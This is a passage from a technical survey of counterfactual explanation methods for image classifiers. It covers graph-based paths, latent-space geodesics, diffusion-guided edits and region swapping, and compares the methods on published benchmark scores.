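The result depends heavily on how many edges the graph has. In the two-dimensional test, a graph with two neighbours per example and a distance limit of 0.25 produced no counterfactual. Four neighbours and a limit of 0.35 produced one that Poyiadzi and colleagues considered good, while ten neighbours and a limit of 0.80 produced a bad one. They suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears, which makes a bad one less likely.

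### Two zeros become eights

The only test on images used two handwritten zeros from MNIST, with eight as the target class. The classifier was a neural network, and the graph had 50 neighbours per image. Poyiadzi and colleagues show the two resulting paths as rows of pictures and describe a smooth transformation through other zeros to an eight. They report no scores and no comparison with another method on these images, so the test shows that the search can work on digits but not how often it does.

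One clear advantage of FACE over the methods in the previous sections is that it never edits a pixel, so it cannot produce the faint speckle of an adversarial example. Every image on the path is a digit that somebody wrote. However, FACE relies on the classifier to identify eights, so a path could still end at a badly written zero that the classifier misclassifies as an eight. A high confidence threshold makes this less likely.

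### Why images are harder than forms

The edges in these tests are based on Euclidean distance, which compares images pixel by pixel. In the earlier example of a thin white stroke, a neighbour graph would therefore connect the 1 to the 7 made by adding a bar before connecting it to the same 1 moved sideways by one pixel. Weighting the edges by density would not correct these wrong neighbours.

Density is also very hard to estimate from pixels. In 784 dimensions, a ball with a 10% larger radius has about 3 × 10³² times the volume, so a small difference in distance changes the estimate by many orders of magnitude. If the data manifold is a thin surface, realistic images have no density in 784 dimensions, and the formula would need the dimension of the surface, which nobody knows.

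The counterfactual also has to be an existing training image, usually in someone else's handwriting, so it differs from the original in too many ways to show what the classifier used. The last step of the path may be more informative, because it shows two similar images on either side of the decision boundary. How similar they are depends on which images are in the dataset.

Finally, feasibility has little relevance for most images, because nobody has to turn an image of a zero into an eight in the way that a loan applicant has to change their circumstances. Medical scans may be an exception, since a disease can progress through recognisable stages. For other images, a path is useful mainly if it helps the search avoid meaningless changes.

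### Paths that can leave the training examples

Later methods remove some of these limits, although their evidence comes from tables of measurements. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) notes that FACE needs access to the entire dataset and may leave people in sparse regions unconnected to the graph. Its method, LocalFACE, looks up only the nearest neighbours at each step. It moves towards examples with a higher score for the target class until it crosses the boundary, then builds a small graph around that route and finds the shortest weighted path through it.

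During the first stage, a step may end slightly away from any real example. Small and colleagues applied the method to intensive care records, with a classifier that predicted whether a patient was ready for discharge. One of the two edge weights they print multiplies length by average density, so among edges that pass the density threshold, a search for the lowest total weight would favour those with lower density. This is presumably not what they intended.

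Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, replace the graph with a model of the density, such as a normalising flow, trained on the data. They then search for a path with up to three bends that keeps the integral of −log p low. Neither the bends nor the end point has to be a training example. On 15 synthetic datasets with 4 to 54 features, the version with a normalising flow found paths with a lower integral than FACE did, even when FACE used the true density. This is not surprising, since FACE could only choose among 1,000 examples, but it shows how much that restriction raises the integral. A single bend was usually enough.

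Valero-Leal and colleagues did not test their method on images. For an MNIST digit, the search would have to choose 1,568 pixel values even for a path with one bend. The path could also end at an adversarial image if the density model assigned that image too high a density.

### Connecting a counterfactual to a correct example

A path can also serve to check a counterfactual that some other method has found. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, worry about small pockets where a classifier gives a label that no training data support. They call a counterfactual e justified if there is a training example a such that:

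- the classifier labels a correctly and gives e the same label
- a continuous path connects e to a without crossing a decision boundary.

In practice, a chain of points replaces the continuous path, with each point closer than ε to the next and all sharing the same label. The chain leads from the counterfactual to a real member of its new class, and only the label has to stay the same along it. FACE instead connects the counterfactual to the query and requires dense data along the way.

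To find unjustified pockets, Laugel and colleagues draw random points around a query, as far out as the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They group the points that the classifier assigns to that class into connected clusters and check whether each cluster contains a correctly classified training example. If a cluster contains none, they extend the search outwards until the cluster reaches such an example or stops growing.

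Across four small datasets, 29% to 81% of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on criminal recidivism records. Laugel and colleagues then tested three existing search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and dataset, 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals returned were justified. Some classifiers, by design, have no isolated pockets of unjustified counterfactuals. A logistic regression, for example, divides the space with a single flat boundary, so all points on the same side are connected.

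For images, this test may not exclude adversarial examples, which are the most important cases to exclude. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments which suggest that adversarial examples count as justified. This is probably because the path can pass through any images that keep the same label. With hundreds of pixels to vary, many such paths connect an adversarial image to a real member of the class. To exclude adversarial examples, the test would also need to restrict paths to meaningful images.

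### Shortest curves in a latent space

One way to keep changes close to real data is to move through a decoder's latent space, because the decoded images resemble the training data, at least near the encodings the decoder was trained on. But decoders stretch and bend the latent space. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a pull-back metric, which measures a step in latent space by how much it changes the decoded output.

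The effect depends on the decoder's Jacobian J(z), a matrix with a row for every pixel and a column for every latent coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes with that coordinate. A small step dz changes the image by about J dz, and the squared pixel length of this change is

‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz

The pull-back metric is the matrix in brackets, M(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z). Suppose that at some point of a two-dimensional latent space M has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate then changes the image by 0.3, but the same step along the second changes it by only 0.05. The length of a whole curve is

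L(γ) = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt

The shortest curve between two points is called a geodesic.

This distance still measures pixel differences, but it adds them up along a series of decoded images, so it can be much larger than the ordinary L2 distance. For example, if a decoder can only produce single thin strokes, a stroke has to slide across the image to move ten pixels sideways. The ten one-pixel moves add up to 63, whereas the L2 distance between the first and last images is 6.3.

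A decoder also produces some image for points in the gaps between encodings, where it has learned nothing. Pegios and colleagues therefore use one that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and they design σ to grow away from the training data. The metric becomes

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the two outputs. The added term makes it expensive to enter a gap. On an artificial surface with a hole in the middle, ordinary gradient descent in latent space ignored the gap, whereas the new metric kept the search closer to the data.

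Pegios and colleagues multiply the gradient of the classification loss by the inverse of M at each step, without computing the geodesic itself. This turns the search away from directions in which a step is long as measured by M. In a second version, they measure changes in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of in the input features.

Pegios and colleagues tested both versions only on the artificial surface, a table of census records and a table of credit records. After 100 steps on the census data, the first version's counterfactuals were on average 0.06 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.33 for ordinary gradient descent. The flip rates were 96% and 99% respectively. The researchers caution that existing ways of modelling the decoder's uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces.

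### Geodesics on photographs

Zaher and colleagues later adapted both versions to photographs, using StyleGAN2, a network that generates detailed images. Their adaptation omits the σ term, so it has no penalty for crossing gaps. The comparison below therefore tests the basic pull-back metric on images but not the full method of Pegios and colleagues.

Zaher and colleagues also propose their own method, which measures the distance between images by comparing the internal responses of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network is less sensitive to faint noise, so these distances should be closer to the differences people see. The method uses this network only to measure distance, and the classifier being explained is an ordinary one.

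The search has two stages. It begins with a straight line in latent space from the query to any real image of the target class, and bends the line to minimise the sum of squared changes between neighbouring points:

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ / δt) ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Here g is the generator, zᵢ is the i-th point on the path, hₖ is the response of layer k of the robust network, wₖ is a weight that corrects for the size of the layer, and δt is the spacing between points. In the second stage, the end of the path can move, and a classification loss with a growing weight keeps it in the target class. The method periodically scans the path for points with the target label and makes the one nearest to the query the new end point. Like FACE, the method starts from a real example, but the final image can be new.

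The results below are for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. "Robust FID" is FID computed with a robust network. The semantic margin compares a counterfactual image with its 16 nearest training images from the target class and its 16 nearest from other classes. It is positive if the target-class images are closer on average.

| Search | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS | Semantic margin |
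|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE, with a pixel-distance penalty | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| Gradient descent without a distance | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| Pull-back of pixel distance | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Pull-back of classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Path measured by a robust network | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

Both pull-back metrics did better than REVISE in every column except the flip rate. But their semantic margins were close to zero, so on average the images were about as close to other classes as to the target class. Zaher and colleagues judged many of them to be adversarial examples that look realistic but still show the original kind of animal. Following a path through realistic images is therefore not enough if the distance along it doesn't reflect what a viewer would notice.

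The robust network made a large difference, but part of its lead comes from the choice of scores, because robust FID and the semantic margin also rely on robust networks. Zaher and colleagues did use a different robust network for the margin than for the search. The better FID and LPIPS are more independent evidence. REVISE had the highest flip rate and the smallest L2 distance (0.73, against 1.14 for the robust path), so those two measures alone would have favoured the method with the worst semantic margin. Zaher and colleagues report no test with human judges.

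They also tested whether the result depends on the image at the far end of the initial path by running the search from 15 different target images for each query. When a cat became a dog, the 15 results differed from one another about a fifth as much as random pictures of dogs do. The choice of target image therefore has some effect, but far less than in FACE, where the counterfactual is itself one of the training images.

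Each counterfactual took 3.4 minutes to generate on a high-end graphics processor at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. The method also needs a generator trained on the relevant kind of image, and training one for animals or plant leaves took about 140 hours on such a processor. The path can only pass through images that this generator can produce.

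## Letting a generative model decide which changes are realistic

Restricting a search to images that a generator can produce can also help. A network trained to produce realistic faces rarely produces one covered in adversarial speckle, so searching its outputs should avoid most adversarial examples. These outputs then approximate the data manifold, and similarity is measured as closeness among them.

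Unlike FACE, such a search doesn't need a suitable training example or an estimate of density in 784 dimensions. When a better image generator becomes available, counterfactual methods can often use it unchanged.

### Searching the latent space of an autoencoder

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, developed REVISE mainly for people who want to change an unfavourable decision, such as a refusal of credit. They begin with this problem:

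minimise c(x\*, x) over all x with p(x) > γ, subject to f(x) = 1

Here x\* is the person's record, c is a distance, f is the classifier and 1 is the favourable outcome. The condition p(x) > γ excludes records that are too improbable. Since p is unknown, they train a variational autoencoder on the data and search only among the outputs of its decoder G:

minimise ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ c(x\*, G(z)) over all z

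The classification loss ℓ falls as the favourable outcome becomes more likely, and z is a point in latent space. The search starts at the encoding of x\*, moves z in small steps that reduce the sum, and stops when the decoded record gets the favourable label.

The decoder determines which examples the search can reach, but c still compares the decoded example with the original feature by feature. For images, c could be an ordinary pixel distance. Using one is less of a problem here than in an unrestricted search, because the decoder can hardly produce the faint speckle that a pixel distance counts as a small change.

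Decoded examples are not always realistic, however. For one credit client, REVISE produced a most recent bill of 2,060 but a highest bill of 1,549 over the last six months, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. Decoding can also alter an example before the search has changed anything. When Joshi and colleagues raised λ from 0.00001 to 10 in a test on credit records, the average shift in latent space grew from 0.007 to 0.48, but the average distance c stayed at about 3,607. Most of that distance probably came from the autoencoder's errors in reproducing the original record.

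Joshi and colleagues also tried REVISE on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond, one on only black-haired men and blond women and the other on a more mixed sample. They then used REVISE to change the hair colour, and a third classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It changed in 43% of cases for one hair classifier and 17% for the other. The main text attributes the higher figure to the classifier with the more biased training data, which would mean that counterfactuals can expose such a bias. But the appendix swaps the descriptions of the two classifiers, which would reverse the result.

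*Clarity* (2022) reports that REVISE's images are generally less noisy than those from searches in pixel space, though some are still unrealistic. Variational autoencoders also tend to blur details, while diffusion models produce much sharper images.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each image x with random noise ε:

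zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. At αₜ = 0.64, for example, the mixture contains 0.8 times the image and 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and learns to estimate the noise.

To make a new image, the program:

1. starts with pure noise
2. has the network estimate the noise in the current image
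3. removes a small part of that noise, usually adding a little fresh noise
4. repeats the last two steps, often hundreds of times.

To alter an existing image, the program adds only some of the noise and then removes it. This keeps the overall layout but lets the model redraw the details.

A classifier can steer this process towards a class y. The reason is Bayes' rule, which gives

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

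where ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term on the right points towards more realistic images, and the denoising network supplies it. The second points towards images that the classifier is more likely to label y. In practice, each denoising step becomes

zₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ(zₜ) − Σ(zₜ) ∇L(zₜ), Σ(zₜ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary step, and the program draws the next image from the normal distribution N. The loss L falls as the target class becomes more probable. L can also include a term for closeness to the query image.

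The difficulty is that most classifiers have only been trained on clean images, so their gradients are unreliable on noisy ones.

### Guided denoising: DiME

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, deal with this by giving the classifier a clean image at every step. Their method, DiME, first adds 60 steps' worth of noise to the query image, out of a possible 200. At each step back, it fully denoises a copy of the current image without any steering, shows the clean copy xₜ to the classifier, and uses the resulting gradient to steer the noisy image. The loss is

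L = λ_c L_class(xₜ) + λ_p L_perc(xₜ, x) + η‖zₜ − x‖₁

Two terms in DiME's loss measure closeness to the query. The perceptual loss L_perc, like LPIPS, compares visual features, in this case between the clean copy and the query. The last term is an L1 pixel distance with a weight of only 0.05, which Jeanneret and colleagues added to improve DiME's pixel-distance score. If the label doesn't change, DiME raises λ_c from 8 to 10 and then to 15, and stops if 15 also fails.

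In a small test, DiME changed 97.9% of decisions when the classifier was given the clean copies, but only 19.7% when it was given the noisy images. Adding and removing noise without any steering changed 8.6%, so the generator alone can sometimes change the classifier's decision.

In 2022, DiME produced far more realistic images than earlier methods. On a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs, DiME had an FID of 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, from 2021. DiME changed 97.6% of the classifier's decisions and DiVE changed 44.6%. Giving DiVE more optimisation steps raised the share of decisions it changed to 92.0%, but its FID worsened to 36.8.

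DiME is slow, however, because the clean copies for each explanation need 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, close to the roughly 1,800 network calls that Jeanneret and colleagues report. It also redraws the whole picture, so details such as pendants can change even when the explanation concerns only the smile.

A common measure of such side effects is the number of other attributes of the face that change, such as glasses or hair colour. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that a low count is not always good. If a classifier relies on an attribute that merely tends to accompany smiling, a good counterfactual should change that attribute too.

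### Cleaning an adversarial change: ACE

The same three researchers took a different approach a year later. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with an ordinary adversarial attack but put a diffusion model in front of the classifier:

minimise L_class(F(x′), y′) + λ_d d(x′, x) over all x′

The filter F adds a little noise to the altered image x′ and then removes it. This removes faint speckle too, so the speckle can't change the classifier's answer. The search has to find changes that survive the filter, such as a differently shaped mouth. Apart from F, the search is much the same as the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, and d is an ordinary L1 or L2 pixel distance.

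The optimiser has to trace the effect of each pixel through every denoising step, so ACE uses only five steps per pass. ACE takes about 500 denoising steps per explanation and is 3.6 times faster than DiME. The filter also alters irrelevant details such as hair, so a second stage restores the original image outside the areas that changed most. The next section discusses this idea.

A diffusion model makes pixel distances usable, but the choice of distance still affects the results. On the same smile task, ACE's FID was 1.27 with L1 and 1.90 with L2. The gap was larger on CelebA-HQ, a set of higher-resolution faces, where the FID for changes of apparent age was 5.31 with L1 and 16.4 with L2. Jeanneret and colleagues found that L1 gives small, local edits and L2 broader ones, and they leave the choice to the user.

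FID favours barely changed images. sFID is meant to correct this by splitting the images into two halves and comparing the counterfactuals of one half with the originals of the other. But neither score is good at detecting artefacts. In one test, ACE's unfiltered images, which can contain visible artefacts, had a better FID than the filtered ones (1.87 against 2.64) and almost the same sFID (4.63 against 4.61).

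A small practical test was more encouraging. Many of ACE's counterfactuals suggested that frowning makes the classifier more likely to label a face as old. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the classifier's answer from young to old. ACE did less well on ordinary photographs. When turning zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse, it changed 47% of decisions with L1 and 81% with L2. Jeanneret and colleagues think this is partly because the classifier also relies on the animals' surroundings.

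### Removing the old class and adding the new one: LeapFactual

Like the prototype methods, *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce counterfactuals that look like their new class. The method is meant to separate what makes a digit a five from its other features, such as slant and thickness.

They use flow matching, which trains a network to move points from random noise to encodings of real images. For a noise point z₀ and an image encoding z₁, the network receives a point near the line between them and the classifier's label for the image, and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. After training, following the predicted directions forwards turns noise into an encoding of the chosen class, and following them backwards turns an encoding into noise.

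The network receives the label separately, so the noise doesn't need to encode it and can encode mainly the handwriting style. To turn a five into a three, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the label "five" and forwards with the label "three". A full run in each direction would replace everything specific to the five, so the method takes many partial runs and stops when the classifier's label changes. An optional second stage makes the forward runs slightly longer than the backward ones, which moves the image further into its new class.

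LeapFactual's procedure has no distance term, so how close the result stays to the query depends on what the flow preserves and how soon the search stops. On a set of handwritten digits with measured shapes, 98.7% of LeapFactual's images matched the target class, compared with 82.8% for a method that optimises in latent space. The average relative error in stroke thickness was 0.08 for LeapFactual and 0.17 for the other method. The optional stage raised the share of matching images to 99.1%, but it also moved all six shape measurements further from the original, with the error in digit width rising from 0.21 to 0.28, although Cao and colleagues write that it did not compromise similarity.

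Counterfactuals from the optional stage were more useful for training than ordinary ones. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier of galaxy shapes on a fifth of the available data, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to the training data, labelled with their target classes, reduced accuracy to 79.7%, while adding those from the optional stage raised it to 82.4%. This suggests that many images just past the classifier's boundary do not really belong to their new class.

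LeapFactual needs only the classifier's labels, so a person could take the classifier's place. But training the flow takes a lot of computation when the encodings are long, and short encodings lose detail. *CounterFlow* (2026) tested one competing method only on MNIST, because that method needs a compact latent space, which would have caused large reconstruction errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

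### Giving realism and closeness separate terms

Other recent methods state both requirements explicitly. PLACE, the normalising-flow method of Lenkiewicz and colleagues, minimises

L = λ₁ max(0.5 + ε − p(y′ | x̃), 0) + λ₂ ‖z − z′‖ − λ₃ log p(z′ | y′) + λ₄ LPIPS(x, x̃)

Here z and z′ are the encodings of the query x and the counterfactual x̃. The first term becomes zero once the target class has a probability slightly above one half. The second measures closeness in latent space, the third is the density term described earlier, and the fourth measures closeness in visual features. On faces, PLACE's counterfactuals were closer to the originals than REVISE's (an L2 distance of 93 against 265), but PLACE took 76% longer.

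Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build named attributes, such as "smiling" and "young", into the denoising network itself. To ask for a smile, the user changes the value for "smiling" from 0 to 1. Their method, C-VCE, keeps the result close to the original through a product of experts, which multiplies two probability densities. One is high for images with the requested attributes, and the other is high near the original. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

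s(xₜ, c′) − (xₜ − √αₜ · x̂) / (1 − αₜ)

Here s points towards the requested attributes c′, xₜ is the current noisy encoding and x̂ is the encoding of the original. The second part pulls xₜ back towards the original. It is the gradient of a squared Euclidean distance in latent space, weighted more heavily as the noise decreases. For a gap of 0.3, the pull is 0.83 when 1 − αₜ is 0.36 and 30 when 1 − αₜ is 0.01.

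In the last steps, this pull could restore the original image. To prevent this, C-VCE uses a classifier's gradient to select the relevant parts of the image. The final formula applies only the attribute steering in those parts and only the pull elsewhere, although the theory combines the two.

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, the latent-space version of an earlier method, DVCE. DVCE reduces noise in the classifier's gradient using a second classifier that resists adversarial examples (*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, 2023). C-VCE's average L1 distance was 31% lower than L-DVCE's (0.0156 against 0.0227), and its sFID was slightly better (11.42 against 11.65). Its flip rate was 97.9%, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE.

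Another test shows how much the results depend on the generator's training data. When used to add beards to women's faces, C-VCE changed 1.3% of the decisions and L-DVCE changed 74.8%, although L-DVCE's beards looked pasted on. Oueslati and colleagues count C-VCE's low rate as a strength because bearded women are very rare in CelebA. But bearded women exist, and C-VCE gives no answer to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats them. More generally, a generator provides no way to distinguish an impossible image from one that was merely missing from its training data. A later section discusses whether a generator can also hide the classifier's reasons.

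### Refining an image at one noise level: FiRe

Ordinary guided denoising makes its first edits when the image is very noisy, so they can spread across the picture. By the time the image is nearly clean, it may not be able to change enough to switch class. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by staying at one intermediate noise level. It mixes 60% of the query image with 40% noise and adjusts the mixture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a second type of generator turns the mixture into a clean image in a single step, and the classifier scores the result. The search stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

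FiRe's loss weights the target class at 1, perceptual closeness at 0.20, and a term against local artefacts at 0.01. Changes can accumulate only within masks that follow the classifier's gradient. In a test on smiles, replacing ordinary denoising with a fixed noise level, the idea behind the method's name, improved FID from 31.5 to 19.1. Adding the masks improved it to 4.0, so they contributed at least as much as the fixed noise level. Adaptive step sizes and early stopping brought it to 2.0.

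Too little or too much noise also makes the results worse. With 20% noise, the lowest level tested, the flip rate fell from 99.9% to 87.3%. This setting also changed more of the face's other attributes than any other (3.16 on average, against 1.22 at 40%), although less noise might be expected to keep the image closer to the original. With 80% noise, the flip rate stayed at 99.9%, but FID rose from 2.0 to 12.6.

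FiRe produces 1,000 explanations in 6.4 minutes, about three times faster than *MaskDiME* (2026), a diffusion method that also uses masks based on the classifier's gradients. But FiRe needs a new generator for each dataset, and training one on CelebA took 20 hours on four graphics processors.

Two months later, the same group published *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses an existing generator and flow matching in latent space. It corrects the classifier's push when it conflicts with the generator's. Suppose the generator is moving an encoding in the direction (1, 0) while the classifier pushes it in the direction (−1, 1). The −1 works against the generator and would make the image less realistic, so CLEAR removes it and keeps the push of (0, 1). When the conflict is milder, CLEAR only partly reduces the opposing part. It also copies the original pixels back outside its mask,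 since encoding and decoding alone can change the background. CLEAR ran 58 times faster than DiME.

### Comparing the scores

The scores below are for the same smile task on CelebA-HQ and follow the ACE paper's protocol. Face similarity compares a face-recognition network's responses to the original and the counterfactual, and higher is better. The next column gives the average number of attributes changed.

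| Method | FID | sFID | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE with L2 | 6.93 | 22.0 | 0.84 | 1.87 | at least 95% |
| ACE with L1 | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 | at least 95% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 99.6% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

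Much of the apparent progress in realism comes from leaving more of the photograph unchanged. This helps explain why there seems to be no trade-off between realism and closeness to the original, with the closer methods also looking more realistic. Every method except DiME edits only part of the image, and leaving pixels unchanged improves FID. DiME's FID is eight times CLEAR's, while its sFID is only 1.6 times as high.

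Flip rates also depend on who runs the test. For changes to apparent age on CelebA, Jeanneret and colleagues reported a flip rate of 99.4% for ACE with L2, but Zeng and colleagues list 77.5% for the same method in the FiRe paper.

### Choosing how much change to accept

A generator rules out many unrealistic images, but it can still produce many smiling faces, from the same person with a faint smile to a different person. Choosing among them requires a measure of how close each face is to the original image and a decision about how much weight to give that closeness.

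A weight that works on one dataset may fail on another. With its default settings, DiME changed only 41% of decisions on CelebA-HQ, and Jeanneret and colleagues had to give the classifier more influence to reach the 97% in the table. When Oueslati and colleagues pushed L-DVCE towards a flip rate of 100%, its sFID rose above 24. They chose a steering strength of 3 for C-VCE after trying values from 1 to 5, and note that the best value can differ between images.

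Methods without a distance term still involve a trade-off between reaching the target label and staying close to the original image. When Cao and colleagues applied LeapFactual to faces, five partial runs gave 70.6% of the images the target label, with an LPIPS distance of 0.149 from the originals. Twenty runs raised these figures to 99.3% and 0.180, while random pairs of faces had an LPIPS distance of 0.555. The user controls the trade-off by choosing the number of runs, much as they would by setting the weight on a distance term.

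## Changing only the regions that separate two classes

A distance between whole images includes every difference, such as pose, lighting and background. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead counts how many regions of the query image have to be replaced before the classifier switches to the target class. The replacements come from a distractor image, a real image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

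In one example from Goyal and colleagues, a classifier labels a seabird a crested auklet, and the user asks why it is not a red-faced cormorant. A heatmap of the evidence for "auklet" might highlight the crown, neck and beak, but a cormorant shares many of these features. Their method picks out the beak in both this photograph and one of a cormorant. If the first bird had a beak like the cormorant's, the classifier would give "cormorant" a higher score. The beak is therefore a contrastive region, a part of the image that moves the classifier from one class towards the other when it is replaced.

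Counting changed regions corrects a problem with pixel distances, which rank faint speckle over a whole photograph as a smaller change than a new beak. The speckle alters every region, so it becomes one of the largest possible changes, while the beak counts as one replacement, however much its pixels differ from the old ones. Because the new content comes from a real photograph, the search can't introduce invented patterns, and there is no need to train a generator or an encoder.

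### Swapping cells of a feature map

The method works on the classifier's internal features rather than cutting and pasting pixels. It splits the classifier into two parts, f and g. The first part, f, turns an image into a feature map, a grid of h by w cells. Each cell holds d numbers that describe what the network has detected around that position. The second part, g, turns the grid into a log-probability for each class. For VGG-16, which Goyal and colleagues used on birds, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers each.

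They write the altered feature map as

f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here, I is the query image, I′ is the distractor image, and I\* is the counterfactual. The gating vector a has one entry per cell, which is 1 if the cell gets new content and 0 if it keeps the old. The permutation matrix P rearranges the distractor's cells, so any cell can go to any position. The symbol ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the vector.

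Suppose each map has three cells with one number each, (1, 4, 2) for the query and (5, 3, 9) for the distractor. To copy the distractor's third cell into the query's second position, we choose a P that moves the 9 to second place and set a to (0, 1, 0), which gives (1, 9, 2).

The minimum-edit problem is then

minimise ‖a‖₁ over a and P, subject to g assigning I\* to the target class

Since a contains only zeros and ones, its L1 norm is the number of replaced cells. Replacing every cell would always work but would only reproduce the distractor image, so the method minimises this number. Because P can move cells freely, copying a beak takes one replacement wherever it appears in the distractor. This removes some of the sensitivity to position that makes pixel distances grow when a stroke moves sideways.

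### Searching for the fewest replacements

Even on a 7 by 7 map, there are about 2.8 million ways to replace two cells with two cells from the distractor. Goyal and colleagues therefore make one replacement at a time. They try each of the distractor's 49 cells in each of the query's 49 positions, which takes 2,401 trials, and keep the replacement that gives the target class the highest probability. They repeat this until the classifier's prediction changes. Each trial runs only g, because f has already processed both images. This greedy search can miss two replacements that work only in combination, so it may make more replacements than necessary.

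For larger maps, they propose a continuous relaxation, which allows fractions in place of zeros and ones. The entries of a must add up to 1, as must those in each row of P, so a cell can temporarily receive a blend of several distractor cells. Gradient descent adjusts the fractions, and an extra loss term pushes them towards 0 or 1. On birds, this found the same replacement as the exhaustive search in 80% of cases. On average, it reached 92% of the best available target-class probability.

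### Results on digits and birds

Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images with a single circle, square or triangle in one of nine positions. The correct regions were known in advance, and the method found them every time. On MNIST, where the feature map has 4 by 4 cells, it needed 2.67 replacements on average. One replacement copied the left-hand stroke of a 4 into an empty part of another digit.

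The main test used the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which has photographs of 200 species. The method needed 7.4 replacements on average when the target class was a random species and 5.3 when it was a species with similar attributes. At least in this comparison, then, the number of replacements works as a measure of similarity.

The explanation depended more on the target class than on which distractor image represented it. When Goyal and colleagues switched to another image of the same target class, the first replacement affected the same cell of the query 78% of the time. When they switched to another target class, the figure fell to 42%.

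The matched regions were less convincing. They lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two regions showed the same labelled body part only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced the query bird's head with the other bird's long legs. An explanation of the form "if this region looked like that one" is hard to learn from when the regions show different body parts.

Goyal and colleagues also paste the chosen region into the query photograph, but only as an illustration. The search swaps cells of the feature map and never tests the pasted picture. The pasted picture's feature map can differ considerably from the edited one, because the cells cover overlapping areas of the image. In VGG-16, each cell of the 7 by 7 map can draw on an area 212 pixels wide, nearly the whole of a 224-pixel image, although the middle of that area usually matters most. After a swap, the neighbouring cells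 still carry traces of the old beak. Perhaps no real image would produce the edited map, in which case g is extrapolating, much as a classifier does on an unrealistic image.

The bird examples also show only the first replacement, although it took five to seven on average to change the classifier's answer. A highlighted pair of regions therefore usually shows the largest single contribution to that change, not a complete counterfactual.

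### Teaching people to recognise birds

If the regions capture what separates two species, they should help people learn to tell the two apart. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 26 machine learning graduate students. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs of two species and then classified five more without help. Students who made a mistake during practice saw one of three kinds of feedback.

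| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% |
| Heatmap for the predicted species (Grad-CAM) | 74.29% |
| Contrastive regions in both images | 78.77% |

Contrastive regions ranked first, but the evidence is weak. Their advantage over no explanation was significant at a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%. Their advantage over Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the areas that support a prediction, reached 51%, which means a gap that large would appear about half the time even if the two methods were equally good. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of that comparison. In a smaller test with nine people who knew no machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with contrastive regions and 61.7% without explanations.

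### Highlighting regions without swapping them

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, kept the paired regions but dropped the search. They combine three heatmaps of the query image:

d = a(predicted class) · ā(target class) · a(confidence)

Each a is a heatmap of how much every location contributes to the quantity in brackets, and ā is a reversed heatmap, which is high where the contribution is low. The product is large only at locations that support the predicted class, give little support to the target class and contribute to the classifier's confidence. Wang and Vasconcelos then swap the two classes and do the same for an image of the target class. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, this highlights the throat and bill on both birds.

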